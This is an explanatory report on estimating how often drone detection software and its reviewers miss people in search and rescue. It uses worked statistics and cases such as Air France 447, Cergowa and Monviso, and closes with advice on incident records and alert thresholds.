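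Other automatic detectors have the same problem. Vehicle-tracking programs commonly assume that each new camera frame offers an independent chance of detection. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) calls this assumption unrealistic for complex detectors, whose results at nearby moments are highly correlated. *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014) explains the cause for robots that look for objects indoors or outdoors. The pictures share the same surroundings, so whatever confuses the detector in one is likely to be in the next, and repeated looks from similar positions add little.

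The independence assumption persists because it makes the arithmetic easy. *Underwater Barrier Sensing Under a Network False-Alarm Budget* (2026) calls it a "tractable approximation" and admits that successive looks may be correlated in practice. The simplification is greater in *Maximizing Detection Probability in UAV Search Missions using Random-Key Optimizers* (2026), which acknowledges that its drone route planner assumes certain detection in every cell the drone visits and counts each repeat visit as worth as much as the first.

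That study also found that random errors in the probability map did little harm to the planned routes, but a map with errors in a consistent direction did far worse than no map. Overestimating the effectiveness of repeated passes causes a consistent error, because it always takes too much probability away from the ground that teams have searched most. That is usually the ground they thought most likely to contain the victim.

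#### When the POD itself is uncertain

Passes can be correlated even if nobody is hidden. Suppose a team does not know how well its software works in a certain kind of heath. The POD is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, so the average is 0.70. If the software is weak there on the first pass, it will be weak on the second too. The chance that both passes miss is the average of 0.1² and 0.5², or 0.13, which gives a cumulative POD of 0.87. Treating the passes as independent, each with a POD of 0.70, gives 0.91.

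Empty passes are also evidence about the software. If the person is in the segment and the first pass finds nothing, the chance that the software is weak there rises from 50% to 83%. Decades ago, in *Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width*, Richardson and Belkin derived the best search plans for a sensor whose sweep width is fixed but unknown. Their method revises the sweep width and the target's location together after each failure. *On the Rate of Expansion of Gamma Search Plans* found that a searcher who is less sure of the sensor should spread out from the most likely spot faster early in the search, and more slowly only after the search has failed for some time. This corrected Richardson and Belkin's general conclusion that more uncertainty means spreading out more slowly.

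### Air France 447

The search for Air France Flight 447 shows what can happen when planners treat an empty search as stronger evidence than it is. Ships listened for underwater beacons, and no camera or detection software was involved. But the planners faced the same problem as a drone team, because they had to decide how much an empty search proved when they were not sure the detector could have worked.

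Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the South Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), who took part in the search, describe it in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, calculated that the wreck had to lie within 40 nautical miles of the last reported position. Each of the two flight recorders had a beacon designed to emit sound signals on contact with water. Two ships listened along the intended flight path for 31 days from 10 June, until the beacons' batteries were due to run out, and heard nothing.

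The BEA then turned to sonar, which maps the seabed by reflected sound. In August 2009 a ship searched an area that the listening ships had not covered. In April and May 2010 other teams searched a rectangle that oceanographers had recommended after tracing the drift of bodies and debris backwards. The oceanographers described the rectangle as a 95% confidence zone. Neither search found the wreck.

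In July 2010 the BEA asked Stone and colleagues to build a probability map from all the evidence, including the failed searches. They represented the wreck's possible positions with 75,000 points and reduced each point's weight according to the chance that the earlier searches would have found a wreck there. This is the Bayesian update described above, applied to points instead of segments.

#### What they assumed about the beacons

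For the listening search, the analysts estimated the chance that the ships would have heard at least one beacon within 1,730 m of their tracks. They calculated from sound levels that this chance was at least 0.9 for a working beacon, but they used 0.9 as the maximum for any sensor because manufacturers' and operators' estimates had tended to be optimistic in past searches.

A beacon might also have broken in the crash. Records of earlier crashes suggested that a single beacon survives with a chance of 0.8. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 0.92. If they were mounted so close that they would survive or fail together, that chance was 0.72. Stone and colleagues gave the second possibility three times the weight of the first, which gave a POD of 0.77.

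Every point within range of a ship's track therefore kept 23% of its weight, but it should have kept all of it if the beacons were silent. If half the probability lay within range before the search, a POD of 0.77 would reduce that share to 19%, whereas with silent beacons it should stay at 50%.

Their description of the method suggests that the reduction may sometimes have been larger. The method multiplies a point's weight by 23% for each track that came within range, and the tracks ran in two directions, so some points probably lay near more than one. A point near two tracks would have kept only 5% of its weight. But a beacon that is broken when the first ship passes is still broken when the second does. If the two beacons survive or fail together, a second track lowers the weight only from 28% to 21%. Treating the tracks as independent is the same mistake as treating a second drone pass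 over a hidden person as independent of the first.

#### Where the wreck lay

Stone and colleagues doubted that the beacons had worked, so they drew a second map that assumed neither had. On 3 April 2011, a week into a new search that began near the centre of the 40-mile circle, the BEA's team found the wreck on the seabed, about 14,000 feet (4,300 m) down. It lay in an area that the listening ships had covered thoroughly, and in a high-probability part of the second map. Investigators later connected a beacon from one of the recovered recorders to a fully charged battery, and it gave no signal.

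The BEA used the first map to plan the successful search, so the overestimated POD did not exclude the wreck's location. Stone and colleagues believe that the likely failure of the beacons made the search long and difficult, and they say that planning the 2010 search without Bayesian methods delayed the discovery by up to a year. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but even a thorough listening search clearly had little chance of finding a wreck whose beacons were silent.

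In hindsight, they would have calculated the chance of beacon failure and the position of the wreck together. This helps because each failed search elsewhere is evidence that the first detector missed its target. As a simplified example, suppose again that half the probability lay within range, that there was a 20% chance both beacons had failed, and that the sensors had a 90% chance of hearing a working pair within range. After the ships hear nothing, the chance that the beacons failed rises to 31%, and the probability that the wreck is within range falls to 22%. If a sonar search with a POD of 0.9 then covers half of the ground outside range and finds nothing, the chance of beacon failure rises to 37%, and the probability that the wreck is within range rises to 34%.

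A drone team can keep the same kind of record for its software. If the team has searched the other places well and found nobody, the software's earlier empty passes deserve less trust than they did on the first day.

### Sending a search that can find different people

A second search helps most when it can find people the first could not. Take the woodland segment with a POA of 0.60 again, and suppose that a dog team has a POD of 0.50 there, whether or not the person is visible from above. In 1,000 operations like this, one drone pass leaves 180 people unfound in the segment. A second drone pass would find about 53 of them, while the dogs would find 90. After two drone passes, a third would find about 7 more people, while the dogs would find about 64. The dogs have a lower POD than the drone had on its first pass, but they would find more of the people still missing because most of those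 people are under the trees, where the drone cannot detect them.

Ground teams and dogs are slow, so a planner may first want to change how the drone searches.

One of the standard patterns in Nilsen's guide for Norwegian police pilots is a star-shaped flight of nine 60 m legs, with a 120-degree turn after each one. It covers everything within about 60 m of a chosen point from at least three directions and takes three to four minutes. A slanting view can reveal somebody under a single tree. Nilsen and colleagues hypothesise that a steep view may work better in closed forest, because a slanting one has to pass through more layers of foliage. This would favour a helicopter with a strong zoom lens. In their trial, the one helicopter crew that relied on cameras alone made its finds from a median height of 366 m, compared with 99 m for the drones.

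If the person and the ground have similar temperatures, a second thermal flight an hour later will probably miss the person for the same reason as the first. Nilsen recommends a colour camera in those conditions, with a searchlight if necessary. After a sunny day, a second thermal flight is more useful once the rocks and trees have cooled. If the first flight was in colour, a thermal flight on a cool morning adds more than another colour flight.

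A team can run a second detector on the pictures it already has, without more flying. This helps most when the second detector works on a different principle from the first. Scientific American's *Drones Are Doing the Dirty, Dangerous Work of Search and Rescue* describes a program called Loc8, which looks for clusters of pixels of a given colour, such as the orange of a missing climber's jacket. It could find a scrap of sleeve that a network trained on whole people misses. But a second detector cannot find anybody who does not appear in the pictures. In the woodland example, it could recover at most the 100 visible people whom the first pass missed, and none of the 200 under the trees.

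Automatic route planners can apply the same principle. Li and colleagues simulated a sensor that, after missing a target once, was likely to miss it again. Their program already accounted for this when updating the map, and it confirmed 61% of the targets. When they also discouraged it from repeating views of little value, it confirmed 71% with about a tenth fewer observations. The rest of the program stayed the same, so the gain came only from choosing different viewpoints.

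### How much credit to give repeated passes

Sometimes a team has only one drone and one detector and has to fly the same ground again. The planner then needs the POD of the second pass for people whom the first pass missed. With that number, the formula for two passes is exact, whether or not the passes are independent:

cumulative POD = 1 − (1 − POD₁) × (1 − POD₂ among those missed)

A trial can measure whether a second flight tends to miss the same people by flying a drone twice over volunteers who stay in place. Suppose the software finds 42 of 60 volunteers on the first flight and misses 18. If the flights were independent, the second would find about 13 of the 18. If 12 of the 18 are invisible from above, it would find about 5. Finding 5 of 18 is a rate of 28%, with an exact 95% interval from 10% to 53%, so even this small trial would rule out the 70% expected under independence. The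 second flight should match the conditions of a real repeat search, including the delay and any change of direction.

SAVIOUR, the Norwegian trial, did not measure this, because the staff moved the volunteers before a crew returned to a sector. But different crews may have searched for volunteers in the same positions, and the organisers logged which volunteer each crew found. Those records might show whether helicopters and drones tended to miss the same people in the spruce.

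A trial with only one pass cannot give the answer. A first-pass POD of 0.70 is compatible with very different shares of hidden people, and the share determines what the second pass is worth. The table gives the results for the segment with a POA of 0.60:

| People hidden from above | POD after one pass | POD after two passes | POA after two empty passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.91 | 12% |
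| 10% | 0.70 | 0.86 | 18% |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.79 | 24% |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 31% |

Without a measurement, the planner can cap the POD that one method may earn, however often the team uses it. If h is the share of people whom the method can never find,

cumulative POD = (1 − h) × [1 − ∏(1 − POD ÷ (1 − h))]

With h at 0.2, this gives the 0.79 and 0.80 of the woodland example.

Stone and colleagues did something similar for another part of the Air France search. Aircraft and ships had looked for floating debris for almost six days before they found any. Multiplying the chances of a miss over all the flights, as if each were independent, made such a long failure look unlikely. They therefore assumed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for reasons they did not know, which limited the search's POD to 30% no matter how many flights the crews made. The 70% was a subjective judgement,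 but leaving it out would have meant assuming that there was no chance of an unknown fault.

Another approach discounts repeated observations but sets no cap on the cumulative POD. *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (2026), which concerns robots that fetch objects, divides an observation's weight by the square root of the number of repeats, and warns that the resulting probabilities may still be inaccurate. If the second and third drone passes counted for 1/√2 and 1/√3 of a full pass, the cumulative POD in the woodland would be 0.87 after two passes and 0.94 after three. These estimates are better than the standard rule's, but they still climb towards 1 with more passes, while the true value never exceeds 0.80. Such a discount suits a detector whose mistakes vary between passes, but for people under a canopy the planner needs a cap.

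A vegetation map gives a first estimate of the upper limit on probability of detection (POD). If closed canopy covers 30% of a segment and the person is equally likely to be anywhere in the segment, a colour camera looking straight down cannot achieve a POD above 0.70. Lost people tend to look for shelter, so the real limit is probably lower.

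## Estimating misses during real searches

A trial measures a detector on ground and in weather that the organisers chose. A real search has different vegetation and light, and often uses a newer version of the software, so the planner needs to know how many people the system would miss in those conditions. Five methods can partly estimate this, four of them during the search. All are biased, and most make the system look better than it is.

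### Rescuers who appear in the pictures

Drones often photograph searchers. If those searchers carry a phone or radio that logs its position, the team can use the searchers as test cases with almost no extra work.

After a flight, someone matches the times in each rescuer's track with the times of the photographs and lists every photograph that covers the rescuer's position. A checker then looks at that spot in each picture and records whether the rescuer is visible and whether the software raised an alert there. Suppose the tracks place 20 rescuers on the photographed ground. The checker can see 12 of them in at least one picture, and the software flagged 9 of those 12. The chance of being visible is then 60%, and the chance of an alert on a visible person is 75%. Multiplying them gives a 45% chance that the software flags a person on the photographed ground.

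Benchmark recall would cover only the 75%, which is the share of visible rescuers detected (9 of 12). The tracks also reveal the eight rescuers under the trees, whom no annotator could have marked. But 20 people are a small sample, and photographing the same rescuer 40 times does not enlarge it. The exact 95% interval runs from 43% to 95% for 9 of 12, and from 23% to 68% for 9 of 20.

The drone's clock and the phone's also have to agree. If they differ by 30 seconds, a person walking at 1 m/s will have covered 30 m, so the checker will look in the wrong place and may record a miss that never happened.

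At Cergowa, 17 members of the mountain rescue service searched alongside police and firefighters. A reviewer looking for the missing man would discard a hit on one of these searchers as a false alarm. That hit counts as correct when measuring the detector, so the reviewer needs a separate button for it.

Nobody has published a count of the search team members the detector missed in the Wu-Murad images. Manzini and Murphy ran two versions of their network on the footage. The first, produced quickly so the search teams would have something to use, drew boxes in 1,522 images at a threshold of 0.5. The second, trained for longer, drew boxes in 1,377 images at 0.6. These totals don't show which version missed fewer people. Counting the searchers each version found would show this for the terrain of the actual search, and somebody could still do it because Manzini and Murphy have published the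 imagery and the models.

Rescuers are poor substitutes for victims, however. They wear bright jackets, keep to paths and gather around the take-off point, which mostly makes them easier to find than somebody lying under a bush in brown clothes, although their upright posture may make them harder to see from directly above. Software that misses rescuers in orange on an open track probably won't find a motionless person in dull clothing, but software that finds all the rescuers may still miss that person.

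### Inserted figures and hidden volunteers

Airport screeners have a similar problem, because bombs are so rare that a screener might never see a real one. Many baggage X-ray machines therefore use threat image projection, which adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag. After the screener responds, the machine reveals that the threat was fake and records whether the screener caught it.

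A rescue team could insert pictures of people into its drone photographs in the same way. Inserting them before the software runs tests the software and the reviewer together, while adding them to the list of alerts tests only whether the reviewer accepts them. Suppose the team inserts 40 pictures before the software runs, the software flags 34, and the reviewer accepts 30 of those. The software's recall is 85%, the reviewer's acceptance rate is 88%, and the two together find 75%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 59% to 87%.

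These numbers leave out people outside the frame or under closed canopy, because the program puts every figure where the camera can see it. The software may also react to the pasting instead of the person if a cut-out is sharper than the picture around it or its shadow points the wrong way. The team can check for this by pasting in logs and boulders cut out in the same way. If the software flags those about as often as it flags people, the test doesn't measure how well it detects people. Using cut-outs of the team's own members, photographed the same day with the same camera, avoids some of these mismatches.

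Inserted figures also change the reviewer's behaviour. People overlook more targets when targets are rare, so a reviewer who sees a test figure every hundred pictures will probably be more alert than one who sees none. The measured miss rate would then be too low for searches without test figures. Airports avoid this bias by inserting test images all the time, and a rescue team that did the same would measure the miss rate of its normal practice.

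#### Consent, distraction and delay

The team can test the software without a live search by inserting human figures into a copy of the photographs and running the software on that copy. Only the test of the human reviewer has to happen during a real search, and that test carries the risks.

The reviewers should agree to the tests before any search begins, and the person in command should know when the tests are running. Relatives may be nearby, and measuring the miss rate does not justify the harm to a father who hears "I've got someone" and then "no, it was a test". After the Cergowa search, Niedzielski and colleagues recommended, for general reasons, that the pilot and the analyst work at a stand away from third parties. A team should use test figures only if it follows this recommendation.

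Test hits add little review time. At the Cergowa analyst's pace, eight would have added about half a minute. A test alert mistaken for a real one would delay the search far more. The ground team at Cergowa set out four minutes after the report of the find, so the program must reveal a test figure as soon as the reviewer marks it, before anyone can pass on its coordinates.

The greatest danger is that a reviewer mistakes the real victim for a test figure. Reviewers must therefore mark every person they see and never guess which are real. The program should also show the original picture after each test, in case the inserted figure covered something. If the missing person might die within hours, reviewers should finish the first review without any inserted figures and be tested on a second look at the same pictures.

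A volunteer lying in the real search area would test the whole detection process, including the effect of tree cover. But a full field trial is a bad idea during a live search, because a hidden volunteer can distract a dog, appear in another crew's thermal image or draw a ground team to the wrong spot. In a smaller test, two rescuers already waiting near the take-off point could walk to randomly chosen positions and lie down for one pass of the drone. The commander would have their coordinates and could cancel any alarm they trigger.

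### Two independent reviews

Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations by capture–recapture. They catch, mark and release some animals, then later catch a second sample. The share of marked animals in the second sample estimates the share of the population that they caught the first time.

Searchers can treat drone pictures the same way, with a human reviewer and the software in place of the two catches. A search normally has only one or two missing people, so the count has to include anything that might interest a search team, such as walkers, rucksacks, jackets and tarpaulins. Suppose the reviewer finds 50 people or objects, the software finds 40, and 32 are on both lists.

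Of the software's 40 finds, the reviewer also found 32, or 80%. If the reviewer found 80% of everything in the pictures, the total is 50 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5. In general,

estimated total = (found by reviewer × found by software) ÷ found by both

The two lists together contain 50 + 40 − 32 = 58 different items, so both missed an estimated 4.5. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A standard approximate 95% interval puts the total between the 58 already found and about 68, so both may have missed anywhere from none to about ten.

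Matching errors have a large effect on the estimate. If the checker fails to match four pairs of finds that are the same objects, the overlap drops to 28 and the estimated total rises to 71. The two lists then appear to contain 62 distinct objects, and the estimated number that both missed doubles to about nine.

#### Why shared blind spots make the estimate too low

The calculation assumes that the software is no more likely to find an item because the reviewer found it. This is almost never true of pictures, since a red jacket on grass is easy for both and a grey sleeve under a branch is hard for both. Suppose the pictures contain 100 items, 50 easy and 50 hard. The reviewer and the software each find 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, and within each group their finds are independent:

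| | Easy items | Hard items | All items together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really in the pictures | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by the reviewer | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Found by the software | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Found by both | 40.5 | 4.5 | 45 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Missed by both, estimated | 0.5 | 24.5 | 5 |
| Missed by both, in truth | 0.5 | 24.5 | 25 |

A single calculation for all items gives an estimate of 5 missed by both searchers, but the true number is 25. Most of the items that both found are easy ones, which makes each searcher look better than it is. Separate calculations for easy and hard items give the right answer, so a team should at least split its finds by cover, for instance into open ground, scrub and woodland edge. But each group needs enough shared finds for a reliable estimate, and the 4.5 among the hard items is too few.

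Splitting can't help with items that neither could find. If another 30 objects lie under closed canopy, neither the reviewer nor the software finds them, and the estimate doesn't change. In the Wu-Murad search, reviewers examined the pictures by eye, the private teams ran the colour-search program Loc8, and Manzini and Murphy applied two more methods. None of them found the missing woman. Their agreement is weak evidence about the forest floor, because the same canopy blocked the view for all of them. Applied to the woman herself, the formula would also have divided zero by zero.

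The two reviews must also be independent. If the reviewer sees the software's boxes while working, accepts all 40 and adds 18 more finds, the reviewer has 58 finds and the software 40, with 40 on both lists. The estimated total is then 58, which implies that the reviewer missed nothing. In the comparison of experts and software by Gotovac and colleagues, only the photographs that experts examined without the software's boxes could support an estimate of this kind.

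The estimated total will instead be too high if the commander asks the reviewer to concentrate on pictures without alerts, because the lists will then share too few items. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but it could keep drones over ground that no longer needs them.

A third search that works on a different principle, such as Loc8's colour search, makes the weakness easier to detect. If the software finds 80% of the items the colour search found but only 40% of those the colour search missed, the two searches are not independent, and the simple formula will underestimate the total.

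### Spot checks of pictures without alerts

The most direct way to look for the software's misses is to review the images it did not flag. In the Wu-Murad search, it left 17,382 of the 18,759 images unflagged. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take one person about 48 hours, so a team might check a random sample instead.

Suppose 18,000 pictures have no alert, and a reviewer spends 50 minutes checking 300 of them, chosen at random, and sees nobody. The rule of three, used for trials without a miss, gives an upper 95% bound of 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, on the share of unflagged pictures showing a person. Up to about 180 of the 18,000 could therefore still show a person.

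The bound is even weaker if the reviewer sometimes overlooks people. A reviewer who misses 30% of the people in the sampled pictures has in effect checked only 210 pictures, and the bound rises to about 257.

The sample is of little use when the search is for one missing person. If a single unflagged picture shows the victim, the chance that it is among the 300 is 300 ÷ 18,000, or 1.7%, and the reviewer would have to check 17,100 pictures to have a 95% chance of including it. If the victim appears in three, as the man at Cergowa did, the 300 checks have about a 5% chance of including at least one, and the reviewer would have to check about 11,400 pictures to raise that to 95%.

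The method is better at estimating the software's recall on people in general. Suppose the software correctly flagged 240 pictures with rescuers or walkers in them, and the 300 checks turn up two more pictures where it missed somebody. Two in 300 is 0.67%, which suggests about 120 such pictures among the 18,000. Recall by picture would then be 240 ÷ 360, or 67%. Medical statisticians use the same correction for verification bias, and they also get imprecise estimates when checks find few misses. With only two known misses, the exact interval runs from about 15 to 430 missed pictures, and the recall from 94% down to 36%.

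Random sampling suits that estimate, but other ways of choosing pictures are better for finding the victim. Manzini and Murphy used a colour-anomaly method to select 5,234 images for inspection by eye, including at least 3,857 that the network had not flagged, though they didn't intend this as a check on the network. The rule of three doesn't apply to these images because they were chosen for unusual colours rather than at random. A picture of a bright rucksack was more likely to be selected than it would have been in a random sample, and a picture of somebody in muddy clothes was probably less likely.

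Another option is for people to review just enough photographs to show the whole area once. The makers of SARUAV, the software used at Cergowa, recommend that each picture overlap the next by about 80% and the neighbouring flight line by 60 to 70%. On level ground, reviewers would then need every fifth picture on every second line, or a tenth of the total. For 18,000 pictures, that means 1,800 to review, about five hours of work, which two people could finish in an afternoon. A person in the open would be in at least one of these pictures, but someone partly under a tree might be visible only in pictures the reviewers skipped.

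### Returning to the pictures after the person turns up

Only one method uses real victims. When a walker, a dog or a police patrol finds the missing person, the team can go back to the drone pictures of that location and check whether the system missed the person.

To assign each case to one stage, the checker first lists every picture that covers the place and was taken while the person was there. If there are none, the person was out of frame. Otherwise, the checker looks closely at the exact spot in the pictures. If nobody can make out the person even then, the person was not visible. If the person is visible, the checker uses the log to find out whether the software raised an alert and, if so, whether a reviewer dismissed it.

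Suppose a service's drones photographed the places where 40 missing people were lying at the time. The software led rescuers to 24 of them, and other searchers found the remaining 16 later. When checkers review the pictures, they can see 6 of those 16, none with an alert, but not the other 10. The software's recall is 24 of the 30 visible people, or 80%, and the probability of detection (POD) on photographed ground is 24 of all 40, or 60%. An ordinary log would have recorded only the 24 finds.

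This calculation leaves out people who are never found, and they are probably the hardest to see. If the service has five such cases and all five people lay on photographed ground, the POD is 24 out of 45, or 53%. Both figures are worth reporting.

Hindsight adds a second bias. A checker who knows where the person was found may recognise a boot that no fresh reviewer would have noticed, and so blame the software or the reviewer for a miss caused by tree cover. A fairer test mixes the image with others from the same flight and gives them to people who do not know the outcome.

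#### Cases with a date and a place

At Weitefeld, only the first step was needed. The body was found in August 2025 outside the area in the flight plan, so the volunteers who reviewed the images had not missed it.

The search for a hiker in New Zealand in February 2020 shows what such a check needs. A drone team from Christchurch flew all day and into the night, and reviewers went through about 2,000 images as the flights continued. By Thursday 13 February the searchers had found nothing of note, though they had "discounted" large areas, according to New Zealand Police (2021). That afternoon a search dog called Red and its handler found the hiker's boots in one of the two creek systems with the highest probability of area (POA). A checker could use the position of the boots to list the drone pictures taken of that part of the creek before that afternoon. The reviewers missed a clue if the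 boots are visible in any of those pictures, but if no picture covers the place, the drone search gave no reason to discount it.

Cergowa is a partial example, because the drone had flown twice with a thermal camera and once with a colour camera before the flights that led to the find. According to the coordinates in Niedzielski and colleagues' account, the man was about 720 m west of where a neighbour had last seen him and about 265 m from the point around which the rescuers planned the search. The ground search that night had concentrated on the roads, streams and field edges between those two points.

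The colour flight at 04:13 covered 12 hectares, all well away from where he was found. If he was already lying there at dawn, that flight did not miss him, because it never photographed the place. The thermal flights may not have passed over him, and he may have been somewhere else at 03:00. The check is unreliable if the person moves between the flight and the find, which must be common for people with dementia.

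It would be even more revealing if software found a person in pictures that people had already examined without success, because that would prove that they had missed someone. This did not happen at Cergowa or in the best-known recent find, on Monviso in Italy.

### The finds at Cergowa and on Monviso

Nicola Ivaldo, a 64-year-old surgeon and experienced mountaineer, disappeared on 14 September 2024 while climbing alone on Monviso, a 3,841 m peak near the French border. His practice reported him missing two days later. From 17 September, helicopters, drones and dog teams searched the north and west faces, guided by his phone's last contact with a mast. Rain, wind and then snow hampered the search, which stopped on 9 October without finding any trace of him. This account comes from ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*.

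On 29 July 2025, the Italian mountain rescue corps, CNSAS, flew two drones with high-resolution cameras over 183 hectares of the north face. In five hours they took more than 2,600 photographs from about 50 m above the ground. That afternoon, software that looks for unusual colours and shapes marked a series of places in the photographs to check, including a cluster of red pixels.

Rain and fog delayed the next step. In a Wired passage quoted in NDTV's *Hiker Missing For Nearly A Year Found After AI Spots His Helmet*, drone pilot Saverio Isola says the crew got up at four in the morning to reach a distant point with a view of the gully, and flew a drone there "to see if it was indeed the helmet". It was Ivaldo's helmet, still on his head. His body lay at 3,150 m in the Perotti gully, and a helicopter recovered it. The team confirmed the find on 31 July, less than 72 hours after starting.

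The software examined new pictures in place of human reviewers (Knutsson, 2025, *AI drone finds missing hiker's remains in mountains after 10 months*). So the find is evidence that people would have taken much longer to spot the helmet, but not that they would have missed it. The helmet was also red against grey rock, and the same flight might have found nothing if it had been grey. The news accounts don't give the number of places the software marked, so the false alarm rate is also unknown.

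The autumn 2024 search is more useful for estimating misses because it used drones on the face where the body lay. If CNSAS kept those pictures and their positions, someone could check whether any covered the gully and whether snow had already buried the helmet. A September picture showing the helmet as a red dot would be a documented miss.

There is slightly more evidence on SARUAV. The software raised three alerts in its three pictures of the missing man, but this counts as one person found out of one, which is compatible with any recall above 2.5%. With the recommended overlaps, a spot in the middle of the flight area would appear in a dozen pictures or more. The man may have appeared in only three because he was near the edge of the area or because trees hid him in the others.

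Niedzielski and colleagues also list ten test flights, in which the software flagged 67 of 70 people (96%) in at least one picture. The exact confidence interval is 88% to 99% if all 70 are independent, which is doubtful because 31 were photographed on one flight. The software's makers ran the tests, and at least 50 of the 70 people were in places where the trees had no leaves. The Cergowa search took place in late June, and the search area included dense forest where Niedzielski and colleagues thought rescuers walking 2 m apart could have overlooked the missing man. The 96% is therefore probably too high for much of that area.

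### Why registries of rescues give no miss rate

Murphy and Manzini report that by 2023 an online map kept by the drone manufacturer DJI listed 600 incidents in 39 countries in which drones were credited with saving a total of 1,002 lives. The map is good evidence that drones save lives, but it can't show how often they miss people, because it contains no searches in which the drone found nobody. The 600 incidents could come from 1,000 searches or from 20,000.

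Adding the number of searches to the map would still not be enough to estimate misses, because a search can also fail when the drone never photographed the place where the person was. For every failed search, the map would also need to show where the person was eventually found and whether the drone had photographed that place.

Registries also attribute finds to drones when other people did part of the work. In June 2024 searchers used drones to locate Lukas McClish, who had been lost for ten days in the mountains near Santa Cruz, California. Witnesses had already heard someone yelling for help, according to ABC News' *Hiker found safe after 10 days in Northern California mountains*. The shouts had raised the POA of a small area of forest before the drone was used, so the find is weak evidence of how well a drone would do without them.

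The OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which collects news reports about harm from AI, includes the Monviso find. An automatic labelling system classed it as an "AI Incident" because the software affected human health, although it had harmed nobody. The entry, *AI-Assisted Drone Search Locates Missing Mountaineer in Italian Alps* (2026), describes the earlier effort as "months of unsuccessful human searches", but ExplorersWeb reports that it lasted about three weeks and used drones. The entry therefore omits a failed drone search. Databases built from news reports will tend to do this, since the press covers a helmet found by software but not a drone flight that found nothing.

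For detection software the published record is smaller still. Murphy and Manzini found only three real searches up to 2023 that had used it: the Texas floods of 2015, Cergowa, and the Wu-Murad search. Only Cergowa succeeded. One success in three searches can't be treated as 33% recall, because in the two failures nobody knew whether the victims were in the pictures. The Texas victims had probably drifted one to three miles downriver and lay under mud and debris. Murphy also helped to write the accounts of both failures. Other teams may well have tried software, found nobody and published nothing.

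### What an incident record should contain

Search planners already share data on where lost people are found. The International Search and Rescue Incident Database (ISRID), which the Polish rescue services commonly use, is meant for estimating the probability of area, and that does not require drone pictures. *Limitations of ISRID Statistics* reports that some of the forms contain errors, and that the compilers could not contact more than 5,000 incident commanders to ask about doubtful entries. A record for estimating misses would need far more detail, so the drone and the software should log as much of it as possible automatically.

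| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Position, time, height and camera angle of every picture, including video frames | Working out whether any picture covered the place where the person turned up |
| The original pictures, the software version, the threshold and every box the software scored | Telling whether the software flagged the person, and running later versions on the same pictures |
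| Each alert and the reviewer's decision, with a separate mark for rescuers and bystanders | Separating the software's misses from the reviewer's, and counting known people correctly |
| Rescuers' tracks, clothing and clock settings | Using rescuers as test cases |
| The number of unflagged pictures checked, how the team chose them, and what the checker saw | Estimating recall from spot checks |
| Where, when and how somebody found the person, with posture, clothing and cover, and how long the person had probably been there | Going back to the pictures |
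| Every flight that found nobody, and every search that ended without a find | Counting the searches that registries leave out |

The place and time of the find are the most important details and the easiest to lose. The drone team may have gone home days before a farmer finds the body, and the police who recover it have no reason to tell the team. Someone in the rescue service has to ask for the coordinates, even if that is months later.

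Even with good records, a service needs about 61 visible victims to measure the software's recall to within 10 points either way if the true recall is 80%. At six such cases a year, that would take ten years, and the service would have replaced the software several times by then. Services can shorten the wait by pooling their cases. Keeping the original pictures also helps, because a team can run each new version of the software on every old case. The fairest cases for comparing versions are the people whom walkers, dogs and patrols found, since the old software did not select them.

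## Choosing the alert threshold and deciding that an area has been searched

A drone team has to choose an alert threshold before the flight and decide afterwards whether to leave the area. Both decisions depend on the probability of detection (POD) and also on the number of false alarms, because each false alarm takes time that the team could spend covering more ground.

### What a false alarm costs

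Suppose a drone searches 1 km² along lines 60 m apart at 5 m/s. The lines total 16.7 km and take about 56 minutes to fly. In a trial on similar ground, threshold A gave a POD of 0.7 with 2 false alarms per km², and the lower threshold B gave a POD of 0.9 with 40. The drone hovers for one minute at each alarm while the operator checks it.

| For 1 km² | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | 56 min | 56 min |
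| Checking false alarms | 2 min | 40 min |
| Total | 58 min | 96 min |
| POD | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| POD gained per minute | 1.2 points | 0.9 points |

Threshold A is better when time is scarce. If the team has eight hours and the missing person is equally likely to be anywhere in 10 km², the team can search 8.3 km² with A and 5.0 km² with B. Its probability of success is 58% with A and 45% with B.

Threshold B is better when the area is small enough to search completely. Searching 3 km² takes just under three hours with A, with a 70% chance of finding the person, and just under five hours with B, with a 90% chance. The team could use the extra time for a second flight with A, but two flights take 115 minutes per km², longer than one flight with B. They reach a POD of 0.91 only if the second flight is independent of the first, which is rare.

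The team can also use both thresholds by flying with A, saving the boxes that score between the two, and checking them later. Checking them takes 38 minutes per km² and adds 20 points of POD, or about half a point per minute. Flying over a new square kilometre with A adds 1.2 points per minute. So the team should check the saved boxes first only if the square they came from began with at least 2.3 times the probability of area (POA) of the next unsearched one.

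This follows the general rule in search theory of searching next wherever POA × POD ÷ time is highest. *Fast or Slow* studies a searcher who chooses at each place between a fast look and a slow one that is more likely to find the object, much like choosing between thresholds A and B.

The example also depends on how precisely the trial measured POD. If A found 21 of 30 volunteers and B found 27, the gain of 20 points has a 95% interval from 8 to 39 points. B's POD also has to include the reviewer's mistakes, because a reviewer who has just dismissed 39 bushes may dismiss the person too. If B's reviewer dismisses more than 22% of the people B flags and A's reviewer dismisses none, B finds fewer people than A.

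### How the time per alarm changes the choice

Threshold B yields more POD per minute than A if checking an alarm takes less than about 25 seconds. In the Polish rescue at Cergowa, the analyst needed about four seconds per hit, and at that pace B is better on both measures. B is also better on both if a second person checks the alarms while the drone keeps flying. One reviewer who takes a minute per alarm can keep up with 56 alarms per km² before the drone has to wait.

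Flying speed also matters. Nilsen recommends 2 to 5 m/s for the Norwegian police, and slower flight over dense vegetation. At 2 m/s the square kilometre takes 139 minutes, so 40 minutes of checking adds relatively little. If the PODs stay the same, B and A have nearly identical POD per minute at that speed.

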